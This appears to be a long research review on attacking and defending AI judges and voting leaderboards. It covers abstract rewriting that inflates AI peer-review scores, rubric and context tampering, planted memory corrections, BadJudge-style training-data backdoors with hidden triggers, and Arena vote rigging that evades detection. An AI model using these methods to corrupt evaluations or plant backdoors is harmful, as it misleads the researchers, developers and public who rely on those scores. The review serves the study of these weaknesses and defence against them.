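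Conferences responded with rules for authors. CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference, treats hidden prompts as collusion and an ethics violation, and can reject a paper for them without review. ICLR 2026 took a similar position. The conferences disagree on whether reviewers may use models. NeurIPS 2025 forbade reviewers to share submissions with a language model, and CVPR 2026 banned model-written reviews. ICLR 2026 asked reviewers to disclose any use and held them responsible for the content. ICML 2026 let authors and reviewers choose between no use and limited use, and matched them accordingly. AAAI went furthest in accepting models, officially adding model-written reviews to its first stage.

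An author who only rewrites the abstract would break none of the rules against hidden prompts. Li and colleagues tested such rewrites on 80 rejected conference papers, half written by humans and half AI-generated, with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 Mini as reviewers. A program produced new versions of the abstract, had the AI reviewer rate the paper with each one, kept the highest-rated version and repeated the process up to five times. It left the rest of the paper, about 96% of the text, unchanged. One strategy preserved the abstract's meaning, another wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and a third exaggerated the paper's claims.

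To count as a success, a new abstract had to raise the average of eight reviews by a statistically significant amount. When the best of the three strategies was counted for each paper, about 38% of papers met this standard. Among those papers, the rating rose on average by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. A typical paper gained less, since these averages leave out the roughly 62% of papers on which the attack failed. If those papers' ratings had not changed, the average gains across all papers would be about 0.5 and 0.3 points. Some of the successes are also luck, because with a 5% significance threshold and three attempts per paper, chance alone could produce a success for up to about 14% of papers.

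Even so, the effect is too large to be chance, and it is strongest where it could do most harm, among papers the AI reviewer had clearly rejected. More than half of these gained significantly, compared with fewer than 30% of borderline papers. The process took about five minutes and cost about one dollar per paper. It worked less well on 20 longer papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, where only the fresh-abstract strategy was tried. It succeeded on 20% of them with Gemini 3 Flash and on 5% with GPT 5.4 Mini, which is a single paper, as expected from chance.

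The new abstracts raised the scores for soundness and contribution more than the score for presentation, although the experiments were exactly the same. Clear writing is a legitimate merit, but the reviewers' form has a separate presentation score for it. The new abstracts were also no more fluent by an automatic measure, and those from the fresh-abstract strategy were slightly less so. Because the wording affected the marks for evidence, it is an injected signal even where every sentence is true.

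Larger revisions have larger effects. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) used a program to revise a paper's whole presentation, including its introduction, related work and discussion, while keeping the experiments, figures, equations and numerical results fixed. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini reviewed the papers, which came from a set of more than 500 recent preprints. The average rating rose by 1.21 points out of 10 across all papers, including those whose revisions were unsuccessful, and 75.1% of papers gained at least a full point.

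Yang and colleagues found that emphasising a paper's strengths reliably helped, while trying to argue away its weaknesses often backfired. Repositioning the paper against earlier work and expanding the discussion raised ratings far more than polishing sentences or tables. The AI reviewers could also treat a discussion of a limitation as a solution to it. Human reviewers may well share some of these tendencies, but only AI reviewers can give an author dozens of trial reviews before submission.

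### How well do the defences work?

No defence works for every judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks and 8 defences on 10 judges and found that no model family consistently resisted the attacks. However, its standard attacks had limited effect on PAI-Judge, a judging system in real-world use.

The simplest defense is to put labels or quotation marks around each answer to show the judge where it starts and stops. AlpacaEval 2.0 already did this, and the null models won by imitating its marks. Zheng and colleagues also tested whether keeping the judge's exact prompt template secret and publishing only reworded versions would help. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as judge, they ran their search using only reworded templates and still won 92.1% of comparisons on the official one.

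Filters inspect an answer before the judge sees it. A common type measures perplexity, which is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict, as a string of unrelated words would be. Raina and colleagues tested this type on their universal phrases, using equal numbers of clean and attacked texts. They called it fairly effective, but it wrongly flagged many clean texts. For one two-word phrase, the best threshold caught 99% of the attacked texts, but only 54% of the texts it flagged had been attacked, which means it also flagged about 85% of the clean texts. In the best of their eight cases, the filter caught 85% of attacked texts and wrongly flagged about 23% of clean ones. Zheng and colleagues set their threshold just high enough to pass every answer from the reference model, and their hand-made null answer passed too.

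Other filters look for commands addressed to the judge. They can catch a hidden order to accept a paper, but not a persuasive abstract, which consists of claims about the paper, as any abstract should. To recognise that the claims are too favourable, the filter would have to compare them with the evidence in the paper, which is the reviewer's job. Yang and colleagues add that the edits they tested are visible, fall within normal academic practice and break no current conference policy. A conference could hardly forbid them without also forbidding ordinary revision.

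Changing the judge's instructions can reduce the influence of surface signs. Yin and colleagues warned judges in advance about invented authority, which raised Claude Opus 4.6's rate of correct choices from 78.8% to 90.6% and Gemma 4's from 51.0% to 74.8%. Having each judge criticise its own verdict and then decide again improved results in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias tested. It helped less against invented authority, where the warning corrected 62 of Opus's 106 initial errors and self-criticism corrected only 28. In a typical failure, the model identified the citation as false but still called its verdict unbiased. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that adding framing text around unchanged replies flipped verdicts for some of eight judges but had little effect on others. They also found that a stricter grading prompt cut one judge's flips to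 about a tenth.

To give this kind of warning, the evaluator has to know which bias to warn about. Yin and colleagues also tried a version of the self-criticism in which Opus looked for any bias. With this version, Opus reached 80.8% in the authority test, hardly better than with no intervention.

Asking a judge to reason step by step is less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues combined it with a majority vote over five verdicts from the same judge, the average false-positive rate on master keys fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Leaving the question out of the prompt, so the judge saw only the answer and the reference, worked much better in mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B's rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. Its rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one set of general reasoning questions, where the judge often needs the question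 to assess the answer.

Testers use panels of different judges in the hope that an attack that sways one will not sway the rest. Maloyan attacked single judges with a program that repeatedly altered and rephrased the planted text, and it succeeded against Gemma-3-4B in up to 73.8% of attempts. Against a majority vote of seven different models, the rate was 19.3%. Such panels are usually justified by the Condorcet jury theorem, which says that a majority is more reliable than its members if they err independently and each is right more than half the time. Gemma was not right that often under the attack. Even if seven judges as weak as Gemma erred independently, the attacker would win a majority about 92% of the time.

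The gain therefore came from outvoting Gemma with more resistant models, as Maloyan acknowledges. The comparison is with the most vulnerable judge, so it doesn't show whether the panel also beats its own best member. The judges' independence is also doubtful, because attacks transferred from one open model to another in up to 62.6% of cases. Li and colleagues' abstracts also transferred between reviewer models, less often but with gains of similar size when they did. A panel of closely related models would offer less protection than its size suggests.

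Retraining has produced the largest improvements on master keys. Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded answers that another team had used to train Multi-sub RM. They added 20,000 deliberately worthless answers, each the first sentence of a model-written solution, and labelled them "no". None of the added answers matched the ten test inputs. Master-RM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the enlarged set, accepted master keys 0.1% of the time, and its agreement with human markers on ordinary answers was still 0.90.

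Most of that improvement came from the rest of the training. Multi-sub RM, which has the same base model and lacks only the 20,000 new examples, already had an average rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained base model. The new examples mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. Both they and the test inputs consist largely of openers without content, so the result does not show how the judge would respond to invented citations or a flattering abstract.

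The protection a model gains from retraining can also disappear when documents get longer. Meta SecAlign 8B was trained to ignore planted instructions, and attacks on it succeed close to 0% of the time on earlier benchmarks, where the texts are mostly short. On the synthetic research papers in *LongPIBench*, an attack combining well-known tricks succeeded every time.

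## What happens when a judge's instructions, examples or training data are altered?

A model judge can change its verdict on an answer even when the answer stays the same, because it also reads instructions, examples and other material, which make up the context C in the judging formula. For the airline's judge, this context could have six parts, and different people can change each one.

| Part of the context | What it holds | Who can change it |
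|---|---|---|
| Task description | The judge's role and the form of its verdict | The testers, or anyone else who can edit the prompt template |
| Rubric | The criteria for each mark | The testers, or software that rewrites prompts automatically |
| Reference answer | A sample reply and its mark | Whoever writes the test cases |
| Worked examples | Replies that people have already marked | The testers, or whoever controls the program that selects them |
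| Stored corrections | Earlier verdicts that a reviewer overruled | Every reviewer with permission to submit one |
| Other raters' opinions | Vote counts or other judges' marks | Everyone who votes, and whoever runs the other judges |

The company that hosts the judge can also replace the model, and anyone who contributed to its training data has had a chance to influence it.

An edit to the judge's context distorts the airline's comparison if it favours one version's style, or if it is made after the judge marks the old version but before it marks the new one.

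### Rewording the instructions

Even harmless-looking changes to a scoring prompt alter many marks. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five judges mark 5,421 answers from four datasets on a scale from 1 to 5. Their baseline prompt listed the rubric from 1 to 5, used ordinary digits and had no reference answer. They then changed the prompt in one respect at a time and counted how many marks differed from the baseline. For the 2,780 answers from BiGGen Bench, the largest dataset, the shares were:

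| Judge | Rubric listed from 5 to 1 | Letter grades | Roman numerals | Reference answer worth 5 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 30.5% | 33.0% | 36.5% |

A changed mark isn't necessarily a worse one. With the reversed rubric, GPT-4o's correlation with human marks rose slightly, from 0.57 to 0.58. The reference answer changed the most marks for four of the five judges, but it also produced some of the closest agreement with human marks. The table therefore measures how sensitive the judges are, and is only weak evidence of whether their marking got worse.

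Reference answers worth less than full marks caused more trouble. When the prompt included one with a mark between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give similar marks to the answers they were judging. Relabelling the airline's reference reply from 5 to 3 could probably pull other marks towards 3. A single worked example can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues began their study after adding one example of a four-point answer to a judge for a financial assistant, which shifted the marks of unrelated answers, though they don't say by how much.

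A change to the task description can do more harm than any of these. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh used language models to mark a computer-vision exam taken by 570 students. The best setup was off by an average of 1.64 marks out of 35, while two human graders differed by 2.61. A short preamble describing the model as a strict grader raised the average error to at least 8 marks for 14 of 17 open models, and three of them stopped grading altogether. Light retraining on about 3,900 graded answers almost removed the effect in five small models.

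The material that testers leave out also affects the results. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied the material shown to three judges on seven benchmarks. The choice of material affected the results more than the choice of judge, although the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more.

A deliberate edit can be much harder to notice than a strict preamble. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that repeatedly revised a rubric. It kept only versions that did at least as well as the original on a validation benchmark, then chose the one that made the judge agree least with people on a different set of questions. The judge, Qwen3-14B, picked the better of two answers, so guessing would be right half the time. In one test of harmlessness, its accuracy rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on the benchmark but fell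 from 82.6% to 54.7% on the other questions. In a test of helpfulness, accuracy on the other questions fell from 61.9% to 52.4%.

Revising the rubric only to improve the benchmark score did far less damage. When Ding and colleagues did this, accuracy on the other questions fell by 1.5 points for helpfulness and rose by 2.4 for harmlessness. The large losses came from a search that used samples of the questions on which it was meant to lower accuracy. An insider could easily have such samples, since the airline's staff know which replies the judge will score.

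### Telling the judge what others think

Some testers show a judge how other people or models have voted. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured the effect of a false report of such votes. They took 500 pairs of answers that people had already compared and told the judge that most people preferred the worse answer. In a second test, also with 500 pairs, they put the better answer first and inserted a phrase between the two that suggested someone was reconsidering, which made the worse answer look like a revision. They did not change the answers themselves in either test.

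The table gives the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the cue. It covers the seven general-purpose models in the study, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Judge | False majority opinion | Suggestion of second thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 43.6% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.0% | 33.7% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 22.6% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.7% | 7.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.5% | 11.9% |
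| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.1% | 11.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.8% | 8.5% |

A judge's accuracy without the cue was a poor guide to how well it resisted the cue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini all chose correctly in 73% or 74% of the first set of pairs before seeing the false majority, but after seeing it, Claude reversed more than twice as many of its correct verdicts as o4-mini did.

These rates overstate the effect of the cues, because an inconsistent judge will switch some verdicts from right to wrong even without them. Across all 12 biases in the benchmark, Claude switched 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, so inconsistency explains much less of its result.

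If the airline showed its judge the volunteers' vote counts, a rigged vote could distort both scores. The judge and the panel would then agree more often, and the airline might take the agreement as confirmation.

### Saving corrections for later cases

Many teams now save human corrections and reuse them in the judge's prompt. Future AGI's *Feedback*, a page of product documentation, and the company's tutorial describe the usual steps:

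1. A reviewer disagrees with a verdict and records the right one, often with a reason.
2. The software stores the correction with the answer it concerns, along with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning.
3. When a new answer arrives, the software looks for the stored cases with the most similar embeddings.
4. It adds those cases to the judge's prompt as worked examples, and the judge then marks the new answer.

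*Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (2025) applies the same idea to student work, choosing graded submissions that resemble the one being marked. Databricks' *MemAlign* also stores general rules drawn from reviewers' comments. It puts all of these rules into every prompt, along with the most similar past cases.

The aim is to teach a judge a team's own standards from a few dozen comments, without retraining, and there is good evidence that this can work. Nosov, Martinović and colleagues tested it on a Databricks coding product in *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*. Experts scored 50 code notebooks from 1 to 3 on up to nine qualities. For one of these, model training, the judge's average error fell from 0.68 to 0.18 when it received corrections from other notebooks. Two more qualities improved by similar amounts, and the other six did not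 improve significantly.

Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, found a smaller gain from 50 expert corrections. Accuracy on 249 test cases rose from 94.4% to 95.6%, but the share of violations the judge caught rose from 59% to 82%. Their figures imply that the judge caught 18 of 22 violations, up from 13, and raised two more false alarms.

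The same mechanism could spread a mistake. Suppose a reviewer wrongly records that a reply about a cancelled connecting flight deserves full marks even though it never mentions the refund. The software will retrieve this correction whenever the judge marks a similar reply. If another reviewer then approves and saves one of the resulting verdicts, the store holds two wrong examples. An attacker could also word a planted correction to resemble one supplier's replies, which would concentrate the error on that supplier. In MemAlign, a wrong rule could do more damage than a wrong example because rules go into every prompt.

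No published experiment appears to have measured how far one wrong or planted correction spreads through a judge's memory. Nosov and colleagues offer a hint from data exploration, the quality on which their experts disagreed most. The corrections made the judge slightly worse at assessing it, though the change was within the margin of error.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that save their own past work. It found that an agent's output tends to resemble a retrieved record when the two tasks are similar, even if the record is wrong. An agent for medical records answered 16.9% of questions correctly with a fixed memory of 100 records. Its accuracy fell to 13.0% when it saved everything it did, and rose to 38.9% when it saved only runs that matched the known answers. For an agent that detects network attacks, the three results were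 within about three points of each other.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) found that deliberately planted records affected later tasks in four of five memory systems. A long history of harmless conversations already in memory weakened the effect but didn't prevent it. A large store of good corrections might likewise weaken the effect of a bad one, unless the attacker writes it for cases the others don't cover. A judge's memory should also start out cleaner than an agent's, because people write the corrections.

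Deleting a bad record may not remove the rules an agent has drawn from it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how agents turn a mistake into a general rule, act on the rule and then derive it again from the results. Keeping only the raw records and working out new guidance for each task worked better. Databricks says MemAlign updates its memory automatically when a user deletes a record, which would help if the update also removes every rule based on that record.

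### Poisoning the judge's training

An attacker who can alter a judge's training data doesn't need to touch the prompt. In *BadJudge* (ICLR 2025), Tong, Wang and colleagues built judges with a backdoor, a hidden association between a harmless feature (the trigger) and a high score. The attacker also trains their own model to include the trigger in every reply.

The judge was Mistral-7B, trained on an existing set of answers scored from 1 to 5. The attacker's model, a version of Llama 3 8B, answered 80 test prompts, and GPT-4o-mini gave its replies a poor average score of about 1.6. The trigger was a rare, meaningless token, a distinctive style or an unusual sentence structure, and it appeared in 10% of the judge's training examples.

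Tong and colleagues assumed three levels of access. At the lowest level, the attacker posts text online and hopes that a developer will collect it, so they control the text but not its score. The researchers simulated this by adding the trigger to examples that already had top scores. At the second level, a dishonest annotator controls both the text and the score. At the highest level, the attacker also chooses which examples to alter, as when they publish a finished judge for others to download. To simulate this level, the researchers added the trigger to low-scoring examples and raised their scores to 5, so that only the trigger could explain the high score.

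The table gives the average mark from a clean judge and then from a poisoned one, with the poisoned judge's share of top marks in brackets.

| Attacker controls | Rare token | Style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.31 → 2.33 (1%) | 1.55 → 1.24 (0%) | 1.39 → 1.34 (0%) |
| Text and marks | 1.35 → 2.96 (25%) | 2.38 → 4.62 (85%) | 1.38 → 1.70 (10%) |
| Text, marks and choice of examples | 1.51 → 4.90 (94%) | 1.77 → 4.00 (63%) | 1.77 → 4.71 (88%) |

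The danger depends on how much access an attacker has. When the attacker controlled only the text, only the rare token raised the average score, and the judge almost never gave a top mark. With full access, poisoning just 1% of the examples with the rare token raised the average from 1.4 to 4.6. The trigger also worked when it was in the rubric instead of the reply, with the judge giving top marks 67.5% of the time.

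Pairwise judges were also vulnerable, but the attack dominated only when the attacker had full access. In that case, the poisoned judge preferred the attacker's model to a rival in 95% of comparisons, up from 22.5%. A dishonest annotator gained no advantage in this format.

The best defence in the study was model merging, which averages the parameters of two judges trained from the same base model:

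$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

Tong and colleagues merged a judge trained to give marks with one trained to compare answers, weighting them equally (α = 0.5). Both were poisoned, but merging seems to dilute the association with the trigger. In the full-access attack with the rare token, the average mark fell from 4.90 to 1.62 and the share of top marks from 94% to zero. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean replies rose from 45.0% to 53.8%. Further training on clean data reduced the share of top marks to 6%, while showing the judge five worked examples with reasoning reduced it only to 75%.

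Merging did not help against the weakest attack, where the average mark stayed at about 2.4 and agreement on clean replies fell from 55% to 35%. The researchers report these defence results only for the rare token, the easiest trigger to spot. A team that rents its judge from another company can't use merging, because it has no access to the judge's parameters.

### What change control can catch

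Version control records who changed the judge's prompt and when, and lets the airline restore an earlier copy. It would also reveal a swapped rubric or a relabelled reference answer if the files containing them were under version control. In Future AGI's system, a new correction changes the judge's prompt but not the evaluation template or its version number, so two scores with the same version number may come from different prompts. To reproduce a verdict, the airline would also have to save the corrections that the software retrieved for that verdict.

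A hosted judge can change even when the prompt and the corrections do not. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared 12 judges, including five pairs of older and newer models, on 2,377 student essays. In each pair, the newer model marked more harshly or more leniently than the older one, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Marking the same 20 essays with both models was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. Sunkavalli advises teams to fix the model version where they can and to re-mark the same set of essays on a schedule. A fixed version can still become unavailable, as happened when one provider withdrew a model during the study.

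Human review works best against changes that look wrong. A reviewer would probably reject a prompt note saying that the new version's replies are usually excellent. In blind comparisons, however, human reviewers tended to prefer the rubrics from Ding and colleagues' attack to the originals, because the criteria were clear and only their relative weight had changed. For stored corrections, Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* recommends using several expert reviewers, asking for written reasons and including at least 30% negative examples. This should make one person's mistake easier to spot, although a planted correction can come with a plausible reason.

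A fixed test set catches broad changes in the judge's behaviour, but it never activates a backdoor if it doesn't contain the trigger. The fully poisoned pairwise judge in *BadJudge* would have failed such a test because its accuracy on clean answers fell from 79% to 54%. The judge that gave marks would have passed, because its agreement on clean replies rose from 42.5% to 45.0% when the attacker had full access and used the rare token as the trigger.

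Adding test questions helps only if they resemble the cases the change affects. When Ding and colleagues required their rubrics to pass a second benchmark, the loss in the helpfulness test shrank from 9.5 to 4.3 points, but the loss in the harmlessness test stayed at 27.9 points. A majority vote of three judges reduced the harmlessness loss only to 25.7 points, because the altered rubric skewed their judgments in similar ways.

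The human labels in a test set can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the judge's measured error rates then measure its agreement with the labeller, not its correctness. If the person who submitted the wrong correction about cancelled connecting flights also labelled the airline's test set, the judge could score better by repeating the mistake. With independent labels, the airline could run the test set with and without the stored corrections and inspect every verdict that changed. That would expose the wrong correction only if the set included a reply about a cancelled connecting flight.

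## How do injected votes change rankings based on human preference?

The airline's panel votes on pairs of replies, and some public rankings of AI models work the same way on a much larger scale. The best known is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer it anonymously, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names and adds the vote to its data. Anyone can take part, so a dishonest visitor's vote counts as much as an honest visitor's unless the site detects it.

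### From votes to ratings

Arena converts votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor i a single score θ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. The site finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely and converts them to the scale of Elo, the chess rating system, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Arena says it chose Bradley–Terry because it is well proven, quick to compute and easy to extend with other factors, such as the style of an answer.

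With only two models, the fitted chance of winning equals the observed share of wins, so the gap in Elo points is 400·log10(wins/losses). Suppose two models have split 3,000 votes evenly and somebody adds 100 votes for one of them. The count is now 1,600 to 1,500, which gives a gap of about 11 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 23, so the difference is not statistically significant, but a list sorted by rating would still put the favoured model first.

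The same 100 votes matter less when there are more honest ones. If the two models had split 30,000 honest votes evenly, the gap would be about one point. But a new model that has won half of 1,000 votes against opponents with settled ratings would gain about 32 points from 100 extra wins. According to Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the ranking, and typically gets more.

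### How many votes does an attacker need?

To promote one model, an attacker has to recognise its answers while the names are hidden. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested how hard this is, using 22 models from the site. They collected 50 answers from each model to each prompt and trained a simple classifier on the words in the answers. With the best prompts, the classifier could tell most target models' answers from those of other models with over 95% accuracy. Prompts about mathematics or in languages other than English were among the most effective.

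Huang, Nasr and colleagues then simulated attacks on a copy of the ranking with about 1.7 million historical votes. The simulated attacker voted for the target after recognising it and otherwise abstained. They counted votes separately from interactions, which include every prompt the attacker submits, with or without a vote.

| Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
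| 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs so many interactions because the site chooses the models. If it draws two of 129 models at random, a given model appears in 2/129 of battles, or about 1.6%, so the attacker has to submit about 65 prompts for each chance to vote for the target. This rate can change. An earlier version of the platform's policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), mentioned showing new and leading models more often. An attacker promoting a new model would then need fewer interactions, and the model's rating would rest on fewer honest votes.

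The target's rarity also means that a classifier with 95% accuracy would produce many false positives. The researchers tested the classifier on equal numbers of target and other answers, but in the arena nearly all battles involve only other models. With a false-positive rate of 5%, an attacker would wrongly identify the target in more than 2,000 of the 45,000 battles where it was absent. The 696 figure therefore seems to count only votes on the real target. Mistaken votes would go to many different models and mostly cancel out, but they would give the site's operators more suspicious activity to notice.

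Better identification of the target model mainly reduces the number of interactions an attacker needs. *InterPol* (2026), which simulated attacks on about 140,000 battles released in July 2025, notes that the number of votes needed depends mostly on how Bradley–Terry scores are calculated and stays roughly constant across identification methods. Its attacker also voted in some battles without the target, against any of the top three models that appeared.

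### Why votes on other models matter

A Bradley–Terry fit estimates all the scores together, so votes between two models can change the position of a third. Suppose each pair among models A, B and C has met 1,000 times. A and B split their votes 500–500, A beat C 600–400, and B beat C 610–390. The fit puts B about 2 points ahead of A. An attacker then adds 50 votes for C over B. These votes lower B's score and raise C's, which makes A's wins over C count for more. A ends up about 4.5 points ahead of B, although none of the added votes involved A.

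*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that tries to identify both models in every battle, including battles without the target model, and casts whichever vote most helps the target. The researchers tested it on about 1.7 million historical votes covering 129 models. In an idealised test where the attacker knew every model's name, 20,000 rigged battles raised the target by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 places for an attacker who voted only in the target's battles. When the target never appeared in the new battles, the program still raised it by 5 or 6 places.

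Min and colleagues use "votes" for what Huang, Nasr and colleagues call interactions, so their figure of 20,000 is not comparable to the 696 votes. An attacker who waits for the target model would find it in only about 310 of 20,000 battles. A gain of four places from about 310 votes fits well with the 381 votes that moved the lowest-ranked model up four places.

Their attack also worked with imperfect information. When the program could not identify the models in half of the battles, it still gained four to six places, depending on the version. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other users reduced the gain by about one place. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models and about 23,000 English-language votes, the program identified models with a trained classifier instead of being given their names. The average gain was three or five places, depending on the version, in a smaller ranking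 with fewer places to climb.

By November 2026, researchers had simplified the attack so that the voter needs to recognise only the target model. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated a voter who supports the target when it appears and otherwise chooses the worse answer. On a dataset of about 100,000 votes and 55 models, adding up to 10,000 such votes raised models by as many as 15 places and moved 15 different models into the top five. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move, because a small rise in score carried them past several rivals.

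The results depend on the voter being able to recognise the target model. In the same study, a method based on word probabilities identified models with over 80% precision when their parameters were public. A simpler method, used for other models, reached only about 40–50%. Fleisig and colleagues did not test any of this on the live site.

### Honest votes in a rigged contest

Honest votes can also distort a ranking. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, its supporters can ask all their questions in Hungarian and vote for the answers they prefer. Each vote records a real preference, but together the votes are an injected signal because the ranking no longer reflects what ordinary visitors ask.

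Fleisig and colleagues simulated vote injection by adding up to 10,000 battles in the target model's best language. With Hungarian, Reka Core rose 15 places, from 33rd to 18th, the largest gain for any model. These figures may be too high because the added battles were copies of existing ones, and a language qualified with as few as 20 battles. A model's "best" language could therefore be one where it had been lucky, and in a real attack that luck would not last as new votes came in. However, grouping prompts by broader traits, such as creativity and mathematics, gave gains of up to 14 places, so small samples probably don't explain the whole effect.

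Developers could achieve something similar by entering extra models. In another simulation, Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of a model that the target beat unusually often. Most gains were between one and seven places, but one model rose from 19th to 4th. Choosing the battles can raise a model's ranking because models do better against some opponents and prompts than their overall ratings predict. When the researchers combined added copies with selected prompts, one model rose 45 places, though only nine models gained more than ten.

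### Rankings that change without an attack

A ranking can depend on a few votes even when all of them are honest. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed to delete only five votes to change the top model. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change first place. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of the same size, removing two votes was enough to put GPT-4-1106-preview above GPT-4-0125-preview.

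In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets influence a Bradley–Terry score most, because a vote pulls on the score in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up with a weight of 0.1, while a loss pulls it down with a weight of 0.9.

A language model labeled the two votes as untypical of what users would prefer. This is not evidence of cheating, because a strong model sometimes gives a bad answer and some people have unusual tastes.

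Other rankings were more robust. Changing the leader required deleting 28 of 29,845 votes in an arena for image questions and 61 of 24,469 in one for web search. In MT-Bench, which used expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions, it required deleting 92 of 3,355. That is twice the 46 reversals that Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed there, as expected, because reversing a vote removes it and adds its opposite. Even in basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to swap the top two teams.

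The search looks for existing votes to remove, whereas an attacker can only add new ones, so the two deletions and the 696 added votes measure different things. A ranking whose leader changes when a few votes are removed is fragile, but the test cannot show whether anyone rigged it. Either way, first place means very little to someone choosing between the top two models when the gap is that small.

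### What protects the vote?

Huang, Nasr and colleagues told the platform about their attack in August 2024, and Min and colleagues reported theirs in September. The platform already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and checks for malicious users. It then worked with Huang, Nasr and colleagues to add further defences, including logins and CAPTCHAs. In January 2025 it said it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate the ranking, which is some reassurance but does not rule out attempts it had not noticed.

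To compare defences, Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated what an attack would cost:

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

Here N is the number of actions, m is the number that one account can perform before the site blocks it, and the three c terms are the prices of an account, an action and the classifier. The brackets round up to a whole number of accounts. Without defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the attacker pays only about $440 for the classifier. Requiring logins raises the price of an account, since each account needs an email address or phone number. Rate limits lower m, so the attacker needs more accounts.

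The site could also ignore votes on prompts that somebody has used before. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that this adds about $2.20 per action, because the attacker has to train a new classifier for every prompt. If every interaction needs a fresh prompt, moving the second-placed model to first costs about $99,000. But if the rule applies only to prompts that lead to a vote, the attacker can repeat a prompt until the target appears, and the 696 fresh prompts needed cost about $1,500.

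Both estimates assume that a classifier works for only one prompt. Min and colleagues trained a single classifier to tell 25 models apart, and it picked the right model 79% of the time on prompts that were not in its training data. An attacker with such a classifier could avoid most of the extra cost but would make more mistakes.

Checks for abnormal voters compare each person's votes with the pattern expected from honest users. In simulations by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, these checks caught an attacker who voted at random whenever the target model was absent, but easily missed one who followed the public ranking in those battles. Publishing slightly inaccurate ratings would help to catch the second attacker, whose votes would follow the inaccuracies, but it would also give honest readers a less accurate ranking.

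Min and colleagues found a similar weakness. When their program cast about a fifth of its votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the target kept more than 85% of its gain. They also tried discarding votes that contradicted strong expectations. Even under the strictest version, the target gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the loosest. Such a filter also removes honest upsets, which are among the most informative votes when a model has changed or its old rating was wrong.

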